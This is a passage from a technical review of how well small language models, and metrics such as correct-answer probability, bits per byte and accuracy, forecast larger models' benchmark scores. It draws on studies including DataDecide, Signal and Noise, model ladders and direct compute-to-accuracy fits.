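When a question has only two options and the evaluator normalises the probabilities over them, the right option's share, s, determines all three metrics: the Brier score is 2(1 − s)², the difference between the shares is 2s − 1, and the answer is correct if s is above 0.5. With three or more options, s alone is not enough to determine them. Even with two options, the NLL of the right answer among all possible texts does not determine s.

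A forecaster can therefore settle disagreements like those in the ten-step example by using a better curve and better error weights, if the data are good enough to tell the candidate curves apart. Settling disagreements that come from averaging requires the scores for individual questions. Settling those that come from the wrong options also requires forecasts of those options' probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues suggest may be possible but leave to future work.

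Pretraining loss is even further from the target, because it is computed without the task's right or wrong answers. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), in the best case task performance is roughly linear in some one-to-one transformation of validation loss. On other tasks, performance can get worse as models grow, and then no such transformation exists.

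## Measurements on existing models, question by question

Invented examples show that wrong answers can disrupt a trend, but not how often this happens in real models. The main evidence on that is a study of multiple-choice scoring by Schaeffer and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. The design and central claim stayed the same, but the preprint called the wrong options "a new factor" in unpredictability, and the published abstract calls them "a significant factor".

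The study used five families of open models: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. Some are finished models of different sizes, and others are checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in its training. The study tested all of them on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense, using the default settings of EleutherAI's evaluation program.

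Schaeffer and colleagues computed the correlation between score and training compute separately for each benchmark question, across the models in one family, whereas most studies average the scores on a benchmark before looking for a trend. A benchmark with 1,000 questions gives them 1,000 correlations, which show the share of questions on which scores follow compute closely. They used three measures of correlation: Pearson's, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, and Spearman's and Kendall's, which measure only how well the models' order by score matches their order by compute.

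### From log-likelihood to accuracy

The paper repeats this for every score in the calculation that leads from the log-likelihood of the right answer (the NLL without its minus sign) to accuracy. Its main example is ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The table shows how the Spearman correlations changed.

| Score | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | About 90%, in every family |
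| Correct-answer probability | The same, because the order of the models does not change |
| Choice-normalised probability | About 40% |
| Brier score | Little or no further change |
| Accuracy | Lower again |

The drop from 90% to 40% happens when the evaluator divides by the total probability of the listed options. The scores are continuous both before and after that step, so rounding answers to right or wrong cannot have caused the drop.

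Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The researchers summarised each set of correlations in four ways, including the mean and the median. For most benchmarks and model families, the scores ranked in the same order as in the table, and the three correlation measures gave consistent results.

Some of the further drop at accuracy is an artefact of the method, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 never reaches a correlation of 1 across more than two models. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, accuracy switches from 0 to 1 as cleanly as it can, but its Spearman correlation with compute is only 0.58. If the four largest models answer correctly, the correlation is 0.87. This limit does not explain the drop from 90% to 40%, so that drop is the stronger result.

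Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics are "insufficient to guarantee predictable changes", since using a continuous metric does not determine which way a model's probabilities will move as the model grows. In the mirage paper, which shares three authors with this one, switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results. In the later paper, the Brier score tracks compute no better than choice-normalised probability does on individual questions. The two findings are compatible because the average score on a task can improve smoothly while the scores on many of its questions go up and down.

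High correlations do not guarantee accurate forecasts either. Every score in the ten-step example had a perfect rank correlation with compute, yet the straight-line forecasts differed by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A rank correlation measures whether a score moves in a consistent direction, not how far it will move or when one option will overtake another. The study did not include a backtest and lists one as future work.

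The correlations also rest on few points, since each series listed in the paper's appendix has only 6 to 13 models or checkpoints. The INCITE series consists of six checkpoints of a single model, from 240 billion to 1 trillion training tokens, so compute varies only about fourfold. With six points, a score unrelated to compute would have a Spearman correlation above 0.75 about 5% of the time, so chance explains little of the 90%. But over such a short range, a low correlation may only mean that the trend was too small to distinguish from noise.

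### How right and wrong options move together

The researchers plotted each score against the next one in the chain for three benchmarks to find where the information was lost. Before normalisation, a given score corresponded closely to a given amount of compute, but after it, almost any correct-answer probability could occur with almost any choice-normalised probability. The Brier score was easier to predict from the choice-normalised probability than accuracy was, but using it could not recover the information already lost in normalisation.

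They then compared the probability of the right option with that of the wrong ones. Both usually rose with compute. Schaeffer writes on his website that probability "increasingly concentrates on both the correct AND incorrect choices". But the two were only loosely related. Among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude.

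A short calculation shows why this matters. If s is the choice-normalised probability of the right option c, then

ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln P(c) − ln(total probability of the wrong options)

Suppose that extra compute raises the first term, the log-likelihood of the correct answer, from −10 to −6, and the second, for the wrong options, from −9 to −5.2. The log-likelihood improves by 4, but the difference between the terms rises by only 0.2, from −1 to −0.8. If the second term rises by 0.5 more than expected, which is small next to 4, the difference falls by 0.3 instead. Normalising subtracts the rise that all the options share and leaves a small, noisy difference.

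The log-likelihood of the correct answer correlates so well with compute partly because larger models are better at recognising what an answer to the question looks like, which raises the probability of the wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that developers who want predictable signals should perhaps focus on correct-answer probability. This is sensible for checking that a training run is on course, but less helpful for forecasting a model's accuracy, which also depends on the probability of the wrong options.

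On some questions, the trend reverses as models grow. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions of six datasets by difficulty and measured performance on each group with a variant of the Brier score. On the hardest questions, larger models first did worse and then better. On the easiest, performance improved, got worse and then improved steadily. Some of the U-shape may come from the sorting, since the paper defines hard questions as those on which models below the jump in accuracy did badly. Questions chosen for low scores in one range of model sizes will tend to have better scores outside it. Even so, real changes in opposite directions could cancel out and leave the average across groups flat.

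All of Schaeffer's models are small by current standards. The largest has 13 billion parameters. The one trained with the most compute, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, used about 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. The wrong options may matter less for stronger models if those models give the right option more than half of the probability on most questions.

Measurements on some newer models suggest that the spread of probability over the answer options still changes irregularly with model size. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports a measure that is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer options. On ARC, it fell from 0.376 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to 0.298 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it fell from 0.374 at 7 billion parameters to 0.071 at 32 billion, then rose to 0.335 at 72 billion. Qwen showed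 the same reversal on the other three benchmarks in the comparison. A forecaster who had seen only the two smaller Qwen models would have expected the largest to concentrate its probability at least as much as the middle one. The measure covers all the options together, so it does not show whether the correct one gained or lost probability.

### Forecasting the wrong answers

Since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting a separate scaling law to every wrong option of every question. If the curves extrapolated accurately, a forecaster could calculate where the right option overtakes the most probable wrong option, which is where accuracy on that question changes from 0 to 1. But they wrote that, with a spread of several orders of magnitude, it is unclear whether anyone can fit such curves and extrapolate them accurately.

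It is not clear that anyone has done this with compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* uses scores for individual questions, but its continuous score is the probability of the right choice. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the nearest attempt to model the wrong options. It fits a curve to every option of 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, using the answers of 189 models released between 2019 and 2026. The questions have an average of 5.82 options each, which makes about 184,000 curves.

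Their method starts from a formula that psychologists developed for human tests:

share of option k = e^(a_k θ + c_k) ÷ sum of e^(a_j θ + c_j) over all options j

Here θ is the model's ability, c_k is the basic appeal of option k, and a_k is how quickly its appeal grows or shrinks with ability. In this basic version, the right option r and a wrong option w have equal shares when

θ = (c_w − c_r) / (a_r − a_w)

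If a_r is 1.0, a_w is 0.2, c_r is −0.5 and c_w is 0.3, the right option overtakes the wrong one at an ability of 1. A forecast of accuracy needs crossing points like this one. Fei and colleagues also added terms for how confident a model usually is, which answer positions it tends to pick, and how it guesses when a question is too hard.

To test the method, they hid some of the models' answers and predicted them from the rest. The option predicted as most likely matched the hidden answer 70.7% of the time, against 64.3% for the best method that treats all wrong answers alike. When they estimated each model's ability using only the questions it got wrong, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the order based on all the data. Which mistake a model makes therefore depends systematically on its ability, which is encouraging for Schaeffer's proposal. In one ARC Challenge question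 whose right answer is the Sun, for example, models with partial knowledge tend to choose "Saturn".

*FinExam-10K* (2026) also found that models' mistakes are far from random. Across 369 hard questions from professional finance exams, a median of 92.3% of the models' wrong answers to a question fell on the same option, while random choice among the wrong options would give about 60.5%. On 148 of the questions, every wrong answer was the same. Exam writers design wrong options around plausible mistakes, so the clustering may be weaker on other tests. The result also does not show at what size a model stops making the mistake.

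These results fall well short of a forecast. Fei and colleagues estimated a model's ability from its answers to other questions, so they had to test the model before predicting anything about it. A forecaster would have to predict θ from compute and fit the constants for each option without seeing any of the larger models. If every available model gets a question wrong, their answers may give little indication of where the crossing lies. One number for ability may also not be enough, since two models with equal overall scores can be good at different subjects. Fei and colleagues mention this as a limit of their method.

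### Answers without options

Schaeffer's correlations cover only multiple-choice questions. When a model writes out a solution, the evaluator has no list of wrong options to normalise over, and a good continuous score is harder to find. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried the probability that a model gives to the reference solution supplied with each problem. They used Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 128 from MATH, which contains harder competition problems. They related this score to success over k attempts with the formula

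−ln(pass@k) = ξ + K × (−ln G)^κ

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions, and ξ, K and κ are constants fitted separately for each k.

On GSM8K, the relationship's constants were already close to their final values when fitted to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. A formula based on compute alone needed models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the largest model's compute to be as stable. The relationship was less stable on MATH, where κ settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest.

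Even on GSM8K, where the constants were stable, the formula predicted the largest model only about as well as compute alone did. It also takes that model's own value of G as an input. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would have to predict G first, which adds another source of error.

The researchers cannot fully explain why the score works as well as it does. A mathematics problem may have very many valid solutions, and a model can be good at finding them while assigning little probability to the one in the answer key. The researchers also leave open whether the relationship would hold if developers began to optimise for the score.

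## Controlled experiments: which metric lets small models rank training data correctly

A forecast of a large model's accuracy can be wrong because of the metric, the fitted curve or chance, and a single large model is not enough to tell which. A cleaner test is to check whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as large ones. This test needs no fitted curve, and it scores every metric by decision accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. An error of three percentage points in a predicted accuracy is harder to interpret, because it may be harmless or it may be large enough to reverse a choice between two datasets.

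The test is expensive because it requires many large models that nobody would otherwise train. Published models are a poor substitute, since they differ in design and training method as well as in data.

### The DataDecide models

Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, built such a set of models, called DataDecide. They used 25 datasets, including well-known collections of web text such as C4 and FineWeb, more strictly filtered versions, mixtures, and versions with parts such as computer code removed. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, which determine a model's starting values and the order of its data. Training the resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours of processing time on high-end processors.

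The target is the average accuracy of the three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaging over seeds matters because, for some datasets, the standard deviation across repeated runs reached 2 percentage points on most benchmarks.

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. When the researchers ranked the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter target models, they got about 80% of the pairs right. The compute needed varied widely by benchmark. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, 1/100,000 of the target's compute was enough for useful rankings. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, rankings were noticeably better than guessing only when they came from partly trained copies of the target models themselves.

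### Five proxies for the same target

Magnusson and colleagues then kept the large models' accuracy as the target and changed only the score they computed on the small models. They compared five scores, all in per-character form.

Correct-answer probability was at least as good as any other score for most small model sizes. At those sizes, it was clearly better than accuracy on five of the ten benchmarks. On those five, its decision accuracy was already high for very small models and hardly rose with more compute.

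Total probability, the sum of the probabilities of all listed options, did about as well. This is surprising because it can be computed without knowing which option is right. The researchers suggest that it may reflect how much text on the test's subject the model was trained on. If so, a small model's total probability can indicate how well a dataset covers a subject before the model can pick the right answers, and this coverage helps predict which large model will pick them more often.

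Choice-normalised probability and margin, which are continuous but depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, behaved much like accuracy. They started lower on those five benchmarks and caught up only as the models approached the target size. Continuity therefore can't explain the advantage of the first two scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar divide in how scores correlate with compute.

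On tasks where small models score near chance, accuracy was the weakest metric at low compute. Once the small models were within a factor of ten of the target's compute, which happens a little above 300 million parameters, accuracy, margin and choice-normalised probability tended to overtake the two raw likelihoods, whose decision accuracy sometimes fell. This is probably because a model close to the target's size has close to the target's accuracy, while the probability of the right answer is a different quantity from accuracy at any model size.

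DataDecide has only one target size, so it cannot show whether the switch depends on the size of the small model or on its distance from the target. If it depends on distance, raw likelihoods are the better choice for any long-range forecast, but if it depends on size, accuracy may be better for any model above a few hundred million parameters.

### Code and mathematics

The researchers also tried two code benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, on which a model has to write a working program. Small models almost never succeed, so ranking datasets by their success was close to guessing. Ranking datasets by the probability that small models assigned to the correct solution raised decision accuracy to about 80%, and the target was still the large models' success. This is the best evidence in the study for a continuous proxy, because the proxy improved predictions of the score that matters.

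On two mathematics benchmarks, however, decision accuracy stayed near chance under both scores. It rose above 80% only when the researchers also changed the target, ranking the large models by the probability they assigned to the correct solution instead of by how often they answered correctly.

This result shows that small models can predict which large model will find the reference solution most probable, but not which one will solve the most problems, which is what a forecaster wants to know. The probability of a reference solution may be a poor guide to solving problems. Or the 1-billion-parameter models may solve so few problems that their order is mostly chance, which no proxy could predict. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target from problems solved to the probability of the reference solution can be justified. If the order is mostly chance, the change might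 be a sensible stopgap, but someone would have to check it on models large enough to solve a fair number of the problems.

### Good rankings, bad levels and costly mistakes

Magnusson and colleagues also used eight methods to fit scaling laws across several model sizes, and ranked the datasets by predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters. None of the methods gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets using models of one size. Scaling laws could in principle have done better, because a ranking at one size cannot show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow.

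Their errors in predicting the level of accuracy differed far more. The standard two-stage forecast missed the true value by 6.5% on average, or 3.1 percentage points, while a fit straight from compute to accuracy missed by about 43%. Even 3.1 points is a large error, because the best and worst datasets are only 7.6 points apart on the ten-benchmark average, as Viola (2026) calculates in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*. But an error that all datasets share does not affect their order. A forecast can be 20 points too high for every dataset, or ten years late for every dataset in predicting when models will reach a given accuracy, and still have a decision accuracy of 100%.

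Decision accuracy also gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. Viola points out that a ranking could put the worst of the 25 datasets first, order the rest correctly, and still score 92%, because only 24 of the 300 pairs would be wrong. When he ranked the datasets by accuracy, none of the 13 smaller model sizes scored above 89%. The dataset ranked first at a small size scored within one percentage point of the best dataset at 1 billion parameters for only 4 of the 13 sizes. He did not repeat the calculation with raw likelihoods, so they may be better or worse at picking the best dataset.

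*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) defines the harm from choosing the wrong dataset in terms of validation loss, after tuning the large model's training settings separately for each dataset. Magnusson and colleagues used the same formula to choose settings for every dataset, so they may have ranked a dataset too low if it needed unusual settings.

### Signal and noise

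A small model can rank two datasets only if the difference between their scores is larger than the random variation in each. *Signal and Noise*, also from the Allen Institute for AI, turned this into a measurement:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one training run

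CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU have almost the same signal for the DataDecide models, 0.056 and 0.054. But the noise is 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so their signal-to-noise ratios are about 6 and 14, and MMLU's decision accuracy varies less from checkpoint to checkpoint.

The researchers measured noise by how much a benchmark's scores varied between checkpoints of a single training run, so that they would not need repeated runs. To check this measure, they trained 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order).

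They then compared the ratio with decision accuracy for DataDecide models between 60 and 750 million parameters. The correlation was 0.791, so the ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy. The researchers chose their definition of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, which probably inflates the result slightly. But several simpler definitions did almost as well, including the standard deviation divided by the mean.

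### Bits per byte as a remedy

If the ratio matters, switching to a score with a higher ratio should help. The researchers replaced the usual score on 30 benchmarks with bits per byte and repeated two tests. In the first, they used models with 150 million parameters to predict how the 25 datasets would rank for models with 1 billion. In the second, they fitted a scaling law to models of about 1 billion parameters and below, then used it to predict the score of a model with 13 billion. The table shows some of the largest gains and some of the exceptions.

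| Benchmark | Decision accuracy: usual score → bits per byte | Relative forecast error: usual score → bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| MBPP (code) | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93.0% → 93.0% | 5.3% → 0.8% |
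| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.7% → 65.7% | 3.6% → 5.9% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 64.7% → 55.0% | 67.1% → 12.9% |

The reported improvement in decision accuracy on 90.0% of benchmarks seems to count ties as improvements. Decision accuracy rose on 25 of the 30 benchmarks, stayed the same on ARC Easy and AutoBencher, and fell on CommonsenseQA, BBH and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. It fell by two pairs out of 300 on PIQA and by 29 on BBH.

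According to the paper's text, forecast error fell on 73.3% of benchmarks, which would leave eight exceptions, but its full results list only seven: SQuAD, Jeopardy, AutoBencher, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, PIQA and BoolQ. Some of these exceptions arise partly because the researchers divided each miss by the true value, which inflates errors when the true value is close to zero. In one SQuAD fit, the forecast missed by only about 0.05 bits per byte, but the relative error was 32% because the true value was about 0.15. Dividing by the true value also inflates the usual score's error on hard tasks. On one GSM8K variant where accuracy is low, its relative error was 539%.

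A more serious problem is that the target changed along with the proxy. *Signal and Noise* computes decision accuracy using the same metric for small and large models, so the 90.0% for Minerva MATH measures how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. The forecasting test likewise predicts the 13-billion-parameter model's bits per byte, not its accuracy. These results are therefore like the mathematics result in DataDecide after the researchers changed its target. They show that bits per byte is steadier than accuracy, but give little direct evidence that it predicts accuracy. That evidence comes from the DataDecide results where the target stayed fixed, and those gains were less uniform.

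The study also helps explain why the proxies failed on mathematics. With the usual score, the signal-to-noise ratio of GSM8K at 1 billion parameters is 1.2, so the gap between the best and worst of the 25 datasets is only slightly larger than the typical variation between checkpoints of one run. The large models' order on GSM8K is therefore mostly chance, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

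Other remedies had smaller effects than changing the metric. Averaging the last checkpoints of both small and large models raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average by 2.4 points. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 points.

### Beyond one billion parameters

None of the ranking experiments has a target model above about 1 billion parameters, but some measurements on larger models suggest how far the results apply beyond that size. *Signal and Noise* calculated the ratio with the usual scores for models of up to 32 billion parameters. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion, as models began to solve some problems. On SocialIQA, a test about social situations, it fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion to 2.0 at 32 billion. These figures are rougher than the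 earlier ones because the researchers had to measure signal across published models that differ in much more than their training data.

Qian and colleagues compared metrics without using a larger target model. They checked whether each metric rises during training, is clearly above chance, and ranks models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Correct-answer probability was preferable for their 2-billion-parameter models, but accuracy became more competitive in three models with at least 7 billion parameters. Closeness to a target can't explain this change, which suggests that the switch in DataDecide depends at least partly on model size.

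The format of the questions may contribute. Magnusson and colleagues had the models score the full text of each answer without the alternatives in the prompt. Evaluators of larger models often list the options and have the model choose a letter. A model that has learned this format gives nearly all its probability to the listed letters, so correct-answer probability and choice-normalised probability are almost equal. The probability of a letter also reveals little about the model's familiarity with the subject, and that familiarity is probably why raw likelihoods were useful in small models.

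Other researchers have used the DataDecide models to test new proxies, including the library of 80 from Patel and colleagues and a score for reasoning in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025). The most ambitious application is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. The report divides its benchmarks into two suites, using bits per byte for decisions based on models below about 1 billion parameters and ordinary scores for the later stages of training the large models. It also removes BoolQ, because models tended to swing between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no". *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) later used the suite of ordinary scores to compare a new 7-billion-parameter model with its competitors.

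To choose the training data for Olmo 3, the developers trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of sources. For each task, they fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the proportions of the mixture, then looked for the mixture with the lowest predicted average. Models trained on that mixture did better on benchmarks than models trained on the sources in their natural proportions. This supports the procedure as a whole, but testing the metric itself would require training another large model on a mixture chosen with a different metric. The extrapolation is also much longer than any in DataDecide, where the compute gap between models is at most a factor of about 80,000. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used about two million times as much compute as each 30-million-parameter model.

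## Forecasts checked against larger models

The most direct test of a proxy is to forecast a larger model's score from small models and compare the forecast with the actual score. A proxy can rank datasets correctly even if every score it predicts is wrong, and a developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run needs the score itself.

### GPT-4, Llama 3 and model ladders

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early forecast of this kind, for the code benchmark HumanEval. The developers used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the curve

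−(mean of ln(pass rate) over the problems) = α / C^k

Here the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are constants. The curve successfully predicted GPT-4's result on a subset of the problems.

The logarithm makes this score sensitive to early progress, such as a rise from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred. However, the forecast cannot cover problems that a model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The mean logarithm also does not determine the ordinary pass rate, because averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean rather than an arithmetic one. According to the report, performance on a single problem occasionally gets worse with scale, so the regular trend holds for the average rather than for every problem.

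Meta's developers forecast the accuracy of Llama 3 (2024) on one benchmark, ARC Challenge, in two stages. They predicted the length-normalised negative log-likelihood of the right answer from compute, then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues extended the method to eight multiple-choice benchmarks and reduced the compute it required.

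The "ladder" consists of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four versions of each size trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute, and training the larger target took about 200 times as much compute as training the largest ladder model.

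In the first step, the researchers fitted

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is the bits per byte of the right answer. They kept N and D separate because developers now train many models on far more text than would be optimal for their compute. Compute alone cannot distinguish such a model from a larger one trained on less text. The second step used the S-shaped curve from Llama 3, fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints of the ladder models. The researchers also added an artificial point at which a loss of zero gives an accuracy of 100%, to keep the curve from degenerating on noisy benchmarks.

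For both targets, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. These are good results for the compute used, but the researchers had left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their scores were noisy. Among the other eight, accuracy forecasts tended to be worse for benchmarks whose loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of a small model (a correlation of 0.82).

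The error in the first step was not always a good guide to the error in the second. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss on CommonsenseQA was off by 18.5%, but the predicted accuracy was off by 4.7%. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the loss was off by 0.9% and the accuracy by 7.8%. A forecaster who checks only the proxy can therefore overestimate or underestimate the error in the target.

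A closer fit to the small models did not guarantee a better forecast for a larger one. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted the loss from compute alone, the curve fitted the small models less well on every benchmark, but its predictions for the 13-billion-parameter model were slightly better on average, with an error of about 5.9% instead of 6.6%.

### One forecast with three proxies

Bhagia and colleagues also forecast accuracy from each of three proxies. These were the bits per byte of the right answer, a cross-entropy score that takes the wrong answers into account too, and the ordinary loss on web text from C4. The table shows how far each forecast missed the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five of the benchmarks, as a percentage of the true value.

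| Benchmark | Bits per byte of the right answer | Cross-entropy with wrong answers | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7% | 20.2% | 5.0% |
| HellaSwag | 2.5% | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| ARC Easy | 11.4% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| PIQA | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| SocialIQA | 2.7% | 1.2% | 7.6% |

Each proxy has the lowest error on at least one benchmark. On MMLU, the worst proxy has almost 30 times the error of the best, although only the proxy changed and the small models, training data, target and type of curve stayed the same. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model are similar. On ARC Challenge, the forecast using web-text loss missed that model's accuracy by 1.4%, compared with 16.9% for bits per byte and 21.3% for the score that includes wrong answers. The two targets are not independent tests, though, because the forecasts for both use the same fitted curves.

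A proxy has to be easy to predict from compute as well as close to the target. The second proxy depends on the wrong answers, as accuracy does, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that on individual questions, scores that include the wrong options follow compute much less closely. That could explain the second proxy's misses on MMLU and HellaSwag, but not its good result on SocialIQA. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that the web-text loss may do well where the web text and the test cover similar subjects.

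### Skipping the proxy

If proxies are this unreliable, a forecaster might do better without one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make that case with 130 training experiments at Apple. Their largest model has 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion training tokens. They fit accuracy directly to compute with

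−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If guessing gives 25%, for example, an accuracy of 40% becomes a Q of 0.20. The curve starts flat, steepens and then levels off, as accuracy often does. The forecaster in the ten-step example needed this curve, because −ln(success) there was exactly 10 × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.25). Krajewski and colleagues present the curve as an empirical finding and offer no such mechanism for real benchmarks.

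The formula looks almost the same as GPT-4's, but the order of operations differs. OpenAI took the negative logarithm of each problem's pass rate and then averaged, while Krajewski and colleagues average first and then take the negative logarithm. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the first method gives 1.20 and the second 0.69. In general, the two quantities cannot both follow exact power laws on the same problems. Yet both curves gave good forecasts on HumanEval, so a successful forecast over a limited range doesn't prove that a formula is right.

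For the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. All the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers excluded runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance from the fit. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.7% of the true accuracy, or 2.0 percentage points. The errors ranged from 0.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4% on LBPP, a difficult code benchmark. A more flexible curve with a bend and six constants did about equally well, with an average error of 5.0%. Each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

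They then compared both direct forecasts with two-stage forecasts that used NLL as the proxy.

| Forecast | Relative error on larger models | Absolute error | R² on the models used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.96% | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, curve with a bend | 2.71% | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line from NLL to accuracy | 6.67% | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
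| Two-stage, S-shaped curve from NLL to accuracy | 6.35% | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

The direct forecasts are clearly more accurate, but on a narrower set of tasks than the paper implies. It describes the 1.96% and 2.71% figures as averages over all benchmarks, but they equal the averages over just five multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. Including the other seven, which cover tasks such as mathematics and code, raises the direct power law's average error to 4.7%. Direct forecasting has a different advantage on such tasks, which is that it needs no proxy. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which proxy a two-stage forecast should use when a model has to write a working program.

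They attribute the two-stage errors to mistakes in the first step that grow in the second. As support, they say that the two-stage curves often fit the smaller models better than the direct curves do, but extrapolate worse. This is true of the ARC Challenge example they plot, but in the table's averages, both direct curves have a higher R² than both two-stage curves and a lower typical error on the models used for fitting. The two-stage forecasts may therefore have done badly partly because their curves fit those models less well. To settle this, the researchers would need to report the error of each step separately, as Bhagia and colleagues did.

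Two earlier comparisons found the reverse. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in one step, the average error was above 30 points, far higher than with their two-stage method. In DataDecide, the standard two-stage forecast had a much smaller error than a direct fit from compute to accuracy.

The tests differ in ways that could account for this. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated about 200-fold in compute, while the Apple researchers extrapolated 6.7-fold. Bhagia and colleagues' target models had about 570 and 380 training tokens per parameter, well above the ladder's range of 20 to 200, while the main Apple test kept the ratio fixed. Many small models also score near chance, where accuracy gives little information, and the Apple researchers excluded those runs. Direct forecasts seem a good choice for short extrapolations when the forecaster already has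 many models well above chance, but there is much less evidence for them over long extrapolations.

Krajewski and colleagues did test some variations. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens,

−ln(Q) = A / N^α + B / D^β

missed by an average of 6.4% on held-out runs, which included those with the highest ratio of 160 tokens per parameter. For repeated attempts at HumanEval, they found that −ln(pass@k) falls roughly as a power law in k, and falls faster for models with more training compute. Their formula for this missed by 7.9% on held-out combinations of compute and k. When they trained on C4 alone, the basic curve still fitted eight benchmarks well, but performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecast of this kind is therefore only valid for the training data behind it.

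Another variation shows how a short test can reward a doubtful curve. The researchers added a constant to the formula, which allows accuracy to level off below 100%:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α + E

On WebQS, a set of factual questions, this lowered the error from 7.3% to 1.3%. But the fitted curve cannot exceed 51% accuracy, and the researchers think that ceiling is probably wrong. The curve could therefore be badly wrong for a much larger model, even though it would look excellent in a 6.7-fold backtest.

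The fitting method also affected the error. On LBPP, the fitted ceiling was 100%, which leaves the original formula unchanged. The error still fell from 13.4% to 6.2%, apparently because the new fit gave less weight to outlying points.

### Whether the proxy matters

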